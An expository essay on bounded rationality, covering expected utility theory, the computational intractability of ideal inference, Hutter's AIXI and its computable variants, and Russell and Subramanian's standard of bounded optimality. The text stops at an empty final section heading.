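# How agents with limited computation should choose their heuristics

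## Ideal rationality, limited agents and choosing how to choose

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, memory, information and computing power make decisions, and how they should make them. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it, and nearly all of them start from the ideal of a perfectly rational agent. On the standard account, such an agent has consistent beliefs and preferences and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. No person or machine can do this in every case. A limited agent therefore faces the question of which way of deciding it should use, which a perfectly rational agent never faces.

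### The ideal

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. The expected utility of a prospect *P* is

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

where *p* is the probability of each outcome *x* and *u* is its utility. In words: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets. The first offers an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The second has the same outcomes, but a two-thirds chance of losing. For someone who values every euro equally, the first bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and the second is worth 0, so she takes the first. But utility need not be proportional to money. If losing €10 would leave her without the fare home, she might assign that loss a utility of −50 and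 the win a utility of 20. The first bet is then worth −15 and the second even less, so she should refuse both.

The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks prospects as if by expected utility, even if she never calculates it. Ordering requires that she can compare any two prospects, and that if she likes *P* at least as much as *Q*, and *Q* at least as much as *R*, then she likes *P* at least as much as *R*. Continuity requires that, given a good prospect, a middling one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive to her as the middling one, which rules out infinite differences in value. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into both *P* and *Q*, with the same probability,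 never reverses her preference between them.

Some of these conditions are more compelling than others. An agent who cannot rank two careers violates the ordering condition, but she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement that all options be comparable "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality".

In the two bets, the probabilities were given. Usually the agent has to supply her own, as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, so that a certainty gets 1 and the credences in two incompatible possibilities add up to the credence that one or the other holds. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not is incoherent, since the two should sum to 1. Dutch book arguments are meant to show that such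 a person would accept bets that together are certain to lose money. She would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it does not, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Accuracy arguments are meant to show that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. Here, 0.6 and 0.4 are closer if distance is measured by squared error. Preferences that obey the expected-utility axioms are also called coherent.

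### Knowing everything that follows

Coherence is a much stronger consistency requirement than it looks. Under the probability axioms, every logical truth has probability 1, and a conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises that entail it. A coherent agent is therefore already certain of everything that follows from what she is certain of. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

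In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that you do not doubt, so if your credences were coherent you would say it. Chess is a larger example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. Two ideal players would know which of these is true, so one would resign or both would agree a draw before the first move.

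Even checking that one's beliefs are consistent can take too much computation. For a person with 140 logically independent beliefs, an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, a brute-force test of whether they can all be true together may have to go through every way of assigning true or false to them. There are 2¹⁴⁰ of these, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the same number and says that checking that many would take an ultra-fast supercomputer some 20 billion years. It describes them as "pairs" of beliefs, which must be a slip, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.

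In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, Leonard Savage, one of the main developers of the subjective theory of probability, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

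Expected utility theory is about which act to choose. It leaves open how the agent arrives at that act, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* emphasizes. An ideal agent would have no need to calculate expected utilities. Suppose she can turn left, turn right, or sit down to work out which turn is better before taking it. If sitting down has any downside, it is worse than just taking the better turn, and she already knows which turn that is. A limited agent does not know, so sitting down might be worthwhile for her. A theory of agents who never need to think does not help her tell whether it is.

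### Booking a room

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) imagines a traveller who needs a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than 150 dollars and stay within five miles of the venue, in a hotel with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. Choosing which room to book is a first-order decision, a choice among acts in the world. She also has to choose how to search. She could compare every room in the city, or go down the list and take the first one that meets her requirements, which Simon called satisficing. Choosing between these methods is a second-order decision.

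The cost of thinking enters at the second level only. Suppose the full comparison takes an evening that she values at 60 dollars, and on average finds a room worth 40 dollars more to her than the quick search does. Then the quick search is the better procedure by 20 dollars, less the few minutes it takes. None of this makes the room she ends up with any better. As Thorstad puts the point, the costs of deliberation affect the expected utility of decision procedures and do not affect the expected utility of hotel bookings. (Whether a second-rate booking becomes rational because a sensible search produced it is a further question, and a disputed one.)

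The quick search is a heuristic, a procedure that ignores some of the available information or draws only some of the inferences it warrants. An agent might use a heuristic to save effort, or because the full calculation is beyond her. Thorstad adds that in some settings simpler rules reliably do better than complex ones, even without counting the effort they save.

### Simon and Good

The modern subject begins with Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with rational behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they have. He described global rationality as requiring a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ordering of those pay-offs and, in its probabilistic form, a probability for each outcome of each act. He found "a complete lack of evidence"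 that people do or could perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

Economists had always treated some things as fixed constraints, such as prices or the options on offer. Simon's main conceptual move was to argue that part of an agent's environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. How fast an animal can run limits what it can do, and so does how much it can compute. A theory of rational choice should take both as given.

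Simon also saw that an agent can be rational at more than one level. In his example, a man selling his house gets offers day by day. Each morning he sets an acceptance price, and he sells if an offer beats it. Applying the price is trivial, but setting it optimally takes far more information. Simon showed that today's price should equal what the seller can expect to get if he does not sell today and sets his later prices optimally. If waiting would bring him 14,000 dollars on average, he should take anything above 14,000 now. To work out that average, he needs almost complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon's real-life seller instead starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations".

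Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) gave the contrast its lasting names. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions. For example, the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at fixed prices has one correct answer, which does not depend on the shopper's psychology. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. In the diet problem, this depends on how the shopper searches for a diet rather than on which diet they choose.

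The two differ when nobody can find the right answer in time. Simon's example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. Trying every route would find it, but 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. For such problems, Simon argued, a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. The example is somewhat dated, since specialised programs have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities. They used far better procedures than trying every route, which rather supports his point. No known method works quickly on every map.

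The British statistician I. J. Good reached a similar view from probability theory. In *Rational Decisions*, a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, he treated maximising expected utility as the ordinary principle of rationality, but he observed that its rules take time and effort to apply and that a real agent has an interest in limiting both. He came to distinguish two types of rationality. Type I is the ordinary ideal, and Type II is making ideal decisions while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) presents this distinction alongside Simon's.

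Savage's bet on a digit of π shows the difference. Suppose the prize for naming the digit correctly is €5. A type I agent names it. A type II agent reasons that a blind guess has one chance in ten and is worth 50 cents, so computing the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than €4.50. This is sensible, but to weigh the cost of computing, the agent has given each digit credence 1/10, which the ideal forbids. The digit follows from the definition of π, so a coherent agent gives one digit credence 1 and the other nine credence 0.

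### Standards, advice and descriptions

Arguments about bounded rationality easily go wrong because people use the word "theory" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to distinguish three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory covers how people actually add, or how well animals can count. A normative theory sets the standard for a correct answer, which Peano's axioms supply for ordinary arithmetic. A prescriptive theory is advice on how to do better, and it depends on both the standard and the audience. A good curriculum for children differs from a good one for adults, even though 7 + 5 is 12 for both, and Peano's axioms would be a poor starting point for either group.

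The same separation applies to choice. In an experiment Simon describes, people predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X's and 30 per cent O's, with a reward for each correct prediction. Always predicting X gives 70 per cent correct, but almost nobody does this. People look for patterns, guess X about 70 per cent of the time and get 58 per cent right. The finding that people guess this way is descriptive, the judgement that they do worse by it is normative, and the advice to always predict the more common symbol when you can find no pattern is prescriptive.

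The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. A pupil's limitations change how one should teach her to add but not the sum, whereas the parties disagree about whether an agent's limitations change what it is rational for her to do. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points out that the phrase "bounded rationality" obscures this disagreement, because it can mean either the ways in which people fall short of the ideal or a separate standard that incorporates their limits.

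### Replace, apply or approximate

If an agent finds the best decision method its limits allow, does this second-level optimising replace ideal rationality, apply it, or merely approximate it?

Good's type II rationality looks like an application of expected utility theory, since the traveller maximises expected utility once her options include ways of searching as well as rooms. Gregory Wheeler, a philosopher, reports the Bayesian lore that when the hidden burdens of learning are made explicit, the problem becomes the kind of trade-off that Bayesian methods handle well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise allows that habits and heuristics may be efficient techniques for maximising expected utility. Simon conceded that one can formally account for the burden of computation and calculate the best moment to stop, but said that this changes the problem from describing the best solution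 to devising a procedure that somebody can carry out. He had also written in 1955 that the organism does not in general know how great a burden its searching is.

Simon presented his programme as a replacement for expected utility as the standard of rationality, but he was not consistent about this. He granted that to call one procedure more rational than another, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that covers both. Expected utility is the obvious candidate, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Simon nor Good gave it up as the standard in their early writings.

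On the remaining view, the ideal does not change, and limited agents get as close to it as they can. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a reasoner who catches more of her inconsistencies is a better reasoner, even though she will never catch them all. But getting closer to the ideal may not be an improvement. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method that violates transitivity could be better once we account for how hard the options are to evaluate and the errors people make in evaluating them.

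Icard treats the second-order standard as one that a theorist applies from outside. The theorist can rate an agent's way of deciding by how well it performs, minus a penalty for the computation it uses, and the agent need never consider the question. But if the agent has to find the best procedure itself, the search is often as hard as solving the original problem.

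## Establishing which ideals cannot be carried out

The claim that no agent can carry out an ideal may mean any of three things. The calculation may be impractical, meaning that a method exists and would finish, but the agent has better uses for the time. The problem may be intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too fast with the problem's size for faster computers to help much. Or the problem may be uncomputable, meaning that no program solves it, however long it runs.

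The only obstacle to computing Savage's remote digit of π is the cost. Mathematicians have good methods for computing digits of π, so a digit that costs more than the prize today may be cheap to compute in ten years. Cherniak's consistency test is harder to carry out, because each extra belief doubles the number of combinations that a brute-force test has to check. If a computer could test at most 140 beliefs, one a thousand times faster could test only about 150.

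The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could build it into a second program that looks up the prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

### Intractable inference

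An ideal agent has to update its credences on evidence. Computer scientists often study this task in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A medical network of 40 yes-or-no variables with at most three arrows into each needs at most 320 numbers, whereas a table of every combination would need about a trillion. Inference means using the network to calculate a probability given some evidence, such as the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms.

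*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in arbitrary belief networks is NP-hard. This means that a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". A method is quick if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

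Inference is hard because a method for it would also solve Cherniak's consistency problem, which is NP-hard. A logical formula with *n* variables can be represented as a network in which each variable is a fair coin toss and further nodes compute whether the formula is true. The probability that it is true is the share of the 2ⁿ possible assignments that satisfy it. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be true, so calculating it settles whether the formula is consistent.

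Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that even estimating probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, specifies that it is NP-hard to estimate a probability given some evidence to within any fixed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so guaranteeing even a slightly smaller error is NP-hard.

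Suppose you had a quick estimator of this kind. You could treat the formula's being true as the evidence and estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is not 0, so you can safely set the variable to true. Otherwise the real probability is not 1, so you can safely set it to false. You then add that choice to the evidence and go on to the next variable. After *n* estimates you have a complete assignment, which makes the formula true if any assignment can.

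Both theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show how often hard networks occur. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that exact methods take less than exponential time for certain classes of network. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi report in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that Dagum and Luby themselves found a large exception in 1997: efficient approximation is possible when every probability in the network is at least some fixed amount above 0. But the same paper proves that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard in such networks. So a doctor might quickly estimate how likely one disease is and still have no quick way to find the most likely full account of the patient's condition.

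*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that choosing the best action can be hard even for an agent that doesn't have to work out the probabilities. In Liu's setting, an investor knows exactly how a firm's condition, its bookkeeping and its audit together produce a published report, and she must act after reading it. Unless one action is best whatever the firm's condition, no quick method picks the best action for every reporting process and every report, provided that the complexity class P differs from a larger class called PP.

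Lowering her standards doesn't help much. Suppose she can buy or sell, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 1. If she always buys, she gets at least a tenth of the best payoff. Liu proves that, if P differs from NP, no quick deterministic method guarantees her a larger share after every report, even when only two reports are possible. Her prospects improve if she only needs to do well on average and the number of possible reports is modest. She can then simulate the reporting process many times for each condition of the firm, and take the action that did best in the simulations that produced the report she received. With high probability, this gets her close to the best average payoff.

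Cooper's theorem and Dagum and Luby's prove that a quick method for inference would also give quick methods for every problem in NP, so they rule out such a method only if P differs from NP. Most computer scientists believe that it does, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture that the satisfiability problem for simple logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention candidate refutations of this hypothesis that AI systems produced. If one is correct, the worst cases take less time than conjectured, but P may still differ from NP.

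Whether a method counts as "quick" does not determine whether an agent has enough computation to run it. As Liu notes, a quick method can be useless on problems of realistic size, and an exponential one can be fast on small problems.

### An ideal agent for an unknown world

AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts without the probabilities that a Bayesian network is given. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from a simple model in which an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

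AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs that read the agent's actions and output its observations and rewards. The only assumption is that some program describes the real environment, possibly with an element of chance, so the hypotheses include every program.

AIXI gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Hutter took this precise form of Occam's razor from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. After each cycle, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something other than what happened. The weighted mixture of the remaining programs gives a probability to every possible future.

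AIXI then searches through all its possible courses of action for the one with the highest expected reward. If its lifetime ends at cycle *m*, its action in cycle *k* is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is what the environment returns, including the reward *r*, and *q* is a program. The sum on the right adds up the weights of all programs that fit both the past and one imagined future. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment might do in the imagined futures and takes the best action at each of the agent's turns.

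Suppose only two programs have survived. A 10-bit program predicts that the left button always pays 1 and the right button nothing, and a 12-bit program predicts the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives it credence 0.8. With ten presses to go, starting on the left is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, because a wrong first press loses one reward and reveals which button pays. Starting on the right is worth 9.2, so AIXI presses left. This calculation already includes the value of learning, so AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring.

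The theory measures efficiency only by how many cycles the agent needs and ignores how long it computes. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Decryption is easy for AIXI because there is very little to learn. A short program describes how to recover the message from the public key, although it would take an extremely long time to run.

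### How far out of reach

Hutter knew that no program could run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then another program could use a copy of it to create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing as before. But because this environment is a program, it has a fixed positive weight in AIXI's mixture of possible environments, and it is consistent with everything that has happened. The expected value of deviating is therefore at least that weight, which eventually exceeds the expected value of continuing. AIXI would then deviate from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

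Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. Problems that a program can solve are at the bottom. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, is a little higher. No program solves it, but a program can start with the answer "it runs forever", run the given program, and switch to "it stops" if it ever does. This procedure changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right. A problem is limit computable if a program can produce successive answers that converge on the right one. Determining whether a program stops on *every* possible input is harder still, and no program's successive answers converge on the right one in all cases. Each further level needs a more powerful oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question from the level below.

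Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it even with unlimited time. The table shows the lowest level at which they could place each version.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |
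| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition of value | two levels above | one level above |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, redefined value | one level above | limit computable |

Ties make it hard to compute exactly which action is best. If two actions are equally good, a program's estimates of their values get closer and closer, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. Either action would be a fine choice, but it is hard to establish that they are tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

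The other difficulty is in the original definition of value, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. To apply it, the agent has to settle whether an environment will go on producing observations forever, which is as hard as asking whether a program stops on every input. The definition also gives odd advice. Suppose one action pays 1 and then the world ends, while another pays 0.01 and the world goes on forever without further reward. An agent that uses the original definition takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's replacement counts every reward the agent receives, so it takes the 1. With this change, a near-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable. (Their proofs that the original version is *not* limit computable apply to particular choices of programming language for the environments, whereas the proof that AIXI is uncomputable applies to all of them.)

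*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. It finds that a program can approach the resulting values from below only under certain conditions.

### What a limit is worth at a deadline

If an ideal is limit computable, a limited agent could run the converging program for as long as its resources allow and then act on the latest answer. But Hutter warned in 2003 that convergence is extremely slow and that "we can never be sure" of having reached the right output.

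For some programming languages, no program can work out how long the converging program must run to give a near-optimal action. If one could, running the converging program for that long would compute near-optimal AIXI, which Leike and Hutter proved is not computable for those languages.

Moreover, convergence alone doesn't constrain a program's answers before any given deadline. If a program converges on AIXI's choice, so does a version altered to always answer "press left" for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The altered version would be useless to an agent that has to act this century, yet both programs have the same guarantee of convergence. To prefer one of them, the agent needs to know something about how good their early answers are.

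### AIXItl

Hutter's answer to uncomputability was AIXItl, a version that an ordinary computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, any program that printed a huge number would be chosen. So it first checks whether each string up to some maximum length is a proof that some program never overestimates its expected reward, and it discards the programs without such a proof. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

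There are about 2^l programs to run for *t* steps each, so a cycle takes time of order *t* × 2^l. If *l* is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. Running each for one second would make a single cycle last about 4 × 10²² years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A computer that ran a billion billion programs in parallel would still need about 40,000 years, and increasing *l* by one bit would double that time.

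AIXItl must also search for proofs, though only once. Searching proofs of up to *p* bits takes time of order *p*² × 2^p, which is about 10³⁰⁷ steps for *p* = 1,000. Hutter expects *p* to be much larger than *l*.

AIXItl does at least as well as every candidate within the limits, but only as measured by estimates that have short enough proofs, so a program that acts well without such a proof doesn't count. The comparison is also uneven, because AIXItl gets about 2^l times as much computing time as the programs it beats. Anyone with that much computing power could use it to run one good program for longer. AIXItl therefore lacks bounded optimality, the property of doing at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run. Hutter acknowledged that he had in some ways moved the problem to a different level. He had replaced something uncomputable with something computable that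 needs far too much computation to run.

### Bad priors

The target depends on the language in which programs are written, or technically on the choice of a universal Turing machine, because that choice affects a program's length. This hardly matters for prediction. Any such language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors in predicting a sequence that a program generates.

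Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that nothing similar holds for agents that act. Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any policy that a program can follow, however silly, there is a language in which a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment enters a state that Leike and Hutter call hell, where it never gives reward again.

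If rewards average between 0 and 1 and the construction gives AIXI a credence of about 0.99 in the hell environment, then AIXI expects at most about 0.01 from departing from the policy, because it gives even a perfect outcome only a 1 per cent chance. So it sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience never corrects the mistake, because the hell environment and the normal one look identical to an agent that never departs. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI keeps following the policy, although random guessing would get about half the bits right.

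Such a language is rigged, but it is hard to define one that isn't. Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary reference language would not exclude the dogmatic language in the example above. A 7-bit prefix is enough to run ordinary programs in it, and the translator in the other direction is short whenever the policy is simple, as "do nothing" is. The requirement also leaves open which reference language to use. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of language.

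For any computable policy, some choice of prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy does in every environment. This seriously weakens the advice to approximate AIXI, because the advice gives no guidance until somebody has chosen the prior. If they choose badly, more computation brings the agent closer to a bad policy. A limited agent that is too crude to closely follow AIXI with a dogmatic prior might well do better as a result.

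BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds bouts of exploration to AIXI so that its average performance converges on the best possible, whatever the language. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable version. But to guarantee this convergence, BayesExp has to try actions that it has every reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best action available there achieves little.

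No choice of prior would make an agent safe in every environment. Hutter pointed this out in 2003 with two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent is rewarded forever or never. The right action in one is wrong in the other, so any agent that doesn't already know which environment it is in will fail in one of them.

### AIXI as an ideal today

AIXI is still the leading formal account of an ideal agent in an unknown world, at least among the people who work on it. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, call it the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They also say that its theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which is not by itself a recipe for building an engine.

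Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, another paper co-written by Hutter, object to the ideal itself. AIXI treats its own decision-making as outside the world it predicts. Its hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI is uncomputable, so none of them can describe an environment that contains another AIXI. They propose instead an agent that predicts its own actions together with everything else, and suggest it as a possible gold standard for agents that interact with one another. This agent also starts from a prior that covers every computable universe and favours simple ones.

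The 2015 results show that the choice of language can matter even in the limit for an agent that acts. Genewein and colleagues understate this. They write that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, because translators between languages have a fixed length, and that it may matter in practice. They suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that the data serve as the prior, but someone still has to decide which sources are interesting.

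## Deciding what to optimise: an act, a deliberation or a program

The designer of a limited agent could try to make it take the best act each time, deliberate in the best way each time, or run the best program overall. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compared four standards of rationality that differ in what should be optimised, and argued that designers should optimise the program.

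### Four standards

Perfect rationality is the ideal of always taking the act with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian define it in terms of the agent function, which specifies what an agent does at each moment after every possible series of observations. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all agent functions.

A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the act that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that this standard requires the agent to be able to compute the best act in principle, but doesn't limit how much computation the agent can use.

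Under metalevel rationality, an agent carries out the computations that lead to the best result for each decision, counting the time they take against it. Russell and Subramanian read Good's type II rationality this way. In chess with a time limit per move, such an agent would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it could reach before the limit. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and it is often harder than choosing the move.

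A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run in its environment.

| Standard | Quantity to maximise | Set of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | expected utility of the agent's behaviour | all agent functions |
| Calculative rationality | expected utility of an act, ignoring the time spent choosing it | the acts available when thinking began |
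| Metalevel rationality | expected utility of an act, minus the cost of the computations behind it | all combinations of computations and an act, for one decision |
| Bounded optimality | expected utility of everything a program does on a given machine | all programs the machine can run |

In symbols, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

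where *M* is the machine and 𝓛 with subscript *M* is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and *V* is the expected utility of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in them. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so *V* already reflects any harm from the delay.

### Why programs

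Russell and Subramanian's main argument is that acts and computations come from programs, "and it is over programs that designers have control". A designer can write down the ideal act for every situation, but there may be no program that produces those acts in time. An agent function is feasible for a machine if some program running on it produces each act when it is due. Feasibility is much more demanding than computability, which only requires that some program eventually produce each act.

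Suppose the task is to play tournament chess against grandmasters on an ordinary personal computer. Russell and Subramanian say that no program could play perfectly. A program that searched every line to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. Now suppose the computer has eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected score. Some program therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality, even if nobody knows which one.

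The best program may still choose badly in particular cases. Hüllermeier and colleagues mention a parallel in machine learning, where a system has to pick one predictor from a limited family. The predictor with the lowest average error may be wrong on many inputs, because no predictor in the family is right on all of them.

### The mail sorter

To show that designers can build bounded-optimal agents, Russell and Subramanian modelled a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine can choose from several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

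The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the next letter always arrives after a known interval, the machine should run the most accurate network that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run the one network with the highest accuracy minus total time penalty. If the next letter could arrive at any moment, it may do better to run several networks, starting with the fastest.

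For example, suppose a one-second network is right 59 per cent of the time and a three-second network 93 per cent, as Russell and Subramanian's formula gives. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a correctly sorted letter is worth 1. The fast network alone scores 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53 on average, because it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the next letter arrives. The slow one alone scores 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.65. Running the fast one and then the slow one scores 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.93 = 0.74, because the machine can use the fast network's answer if the next letter arrives between one and four seconds, and the slow network's answer if it arrives later.

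Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and letters arriving at random intervals. The best single network and the best sequence both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. They also tried the simple rule of using the network that would finish in time for half the letters. This matched the best single network when letters came every second or two but did far worse when they came more than five seconds apart.

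### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to details. If a programmer finds a way to save one instruction, a program that was optimal yesterday no longer is. The theory of algorithms avoids this problem by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are a fixed factor *k* and a level of complexity *n*₀ such that

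$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

for every rival program *l′* and every *n* above *n*₀. Here *V*\* is a program's value in the worst environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times faster. So in sufficiently complex environments, all the program needs to match any rival is a machine that is faster by a fixed factor.

The definition allows any fixed factor *k*, so a program could qualify even if it needed a machine 2¹⁰⁰ times faster. Such a program would be as useless in practice as AIXItl. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the definition "unless *k* were enormous".

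The relaxed standard lets a designer build a universal program, which works for any deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of one second, then for two seconds, four, eight and so on. The universal program runs these programs in that order and keeps the best answer so far.

This costs at most a factor of four in speed. Suppose a rival running on the ordinary machine has to answer after 4.1 seconds. The program designed for eight seconds does at least as well as the rival. By the time the universal program has finished it, it has also run the programs for one, two and four seconds, for a total of at most 15 seconds. On a machine four times faster, that takes 3.75 seconds. (If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal, the factor is four times the largest factor that any of them needs.)

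In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program on a machine four times faster sorted letters more quickly and accurately than the programs tailored to each arrival rate. The universal program stops working on a letter when the next one arrives. If each second of computation reduces utility but there is no deadline, the program has no such stopping point, so the designer has to supply an aspiration level, the answer quality at which it should stop, as in Simon's satisficing. To set this level correctly, the designer needs to know how good an answer the best program for that rate of loss would give.

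### Three programs for one job

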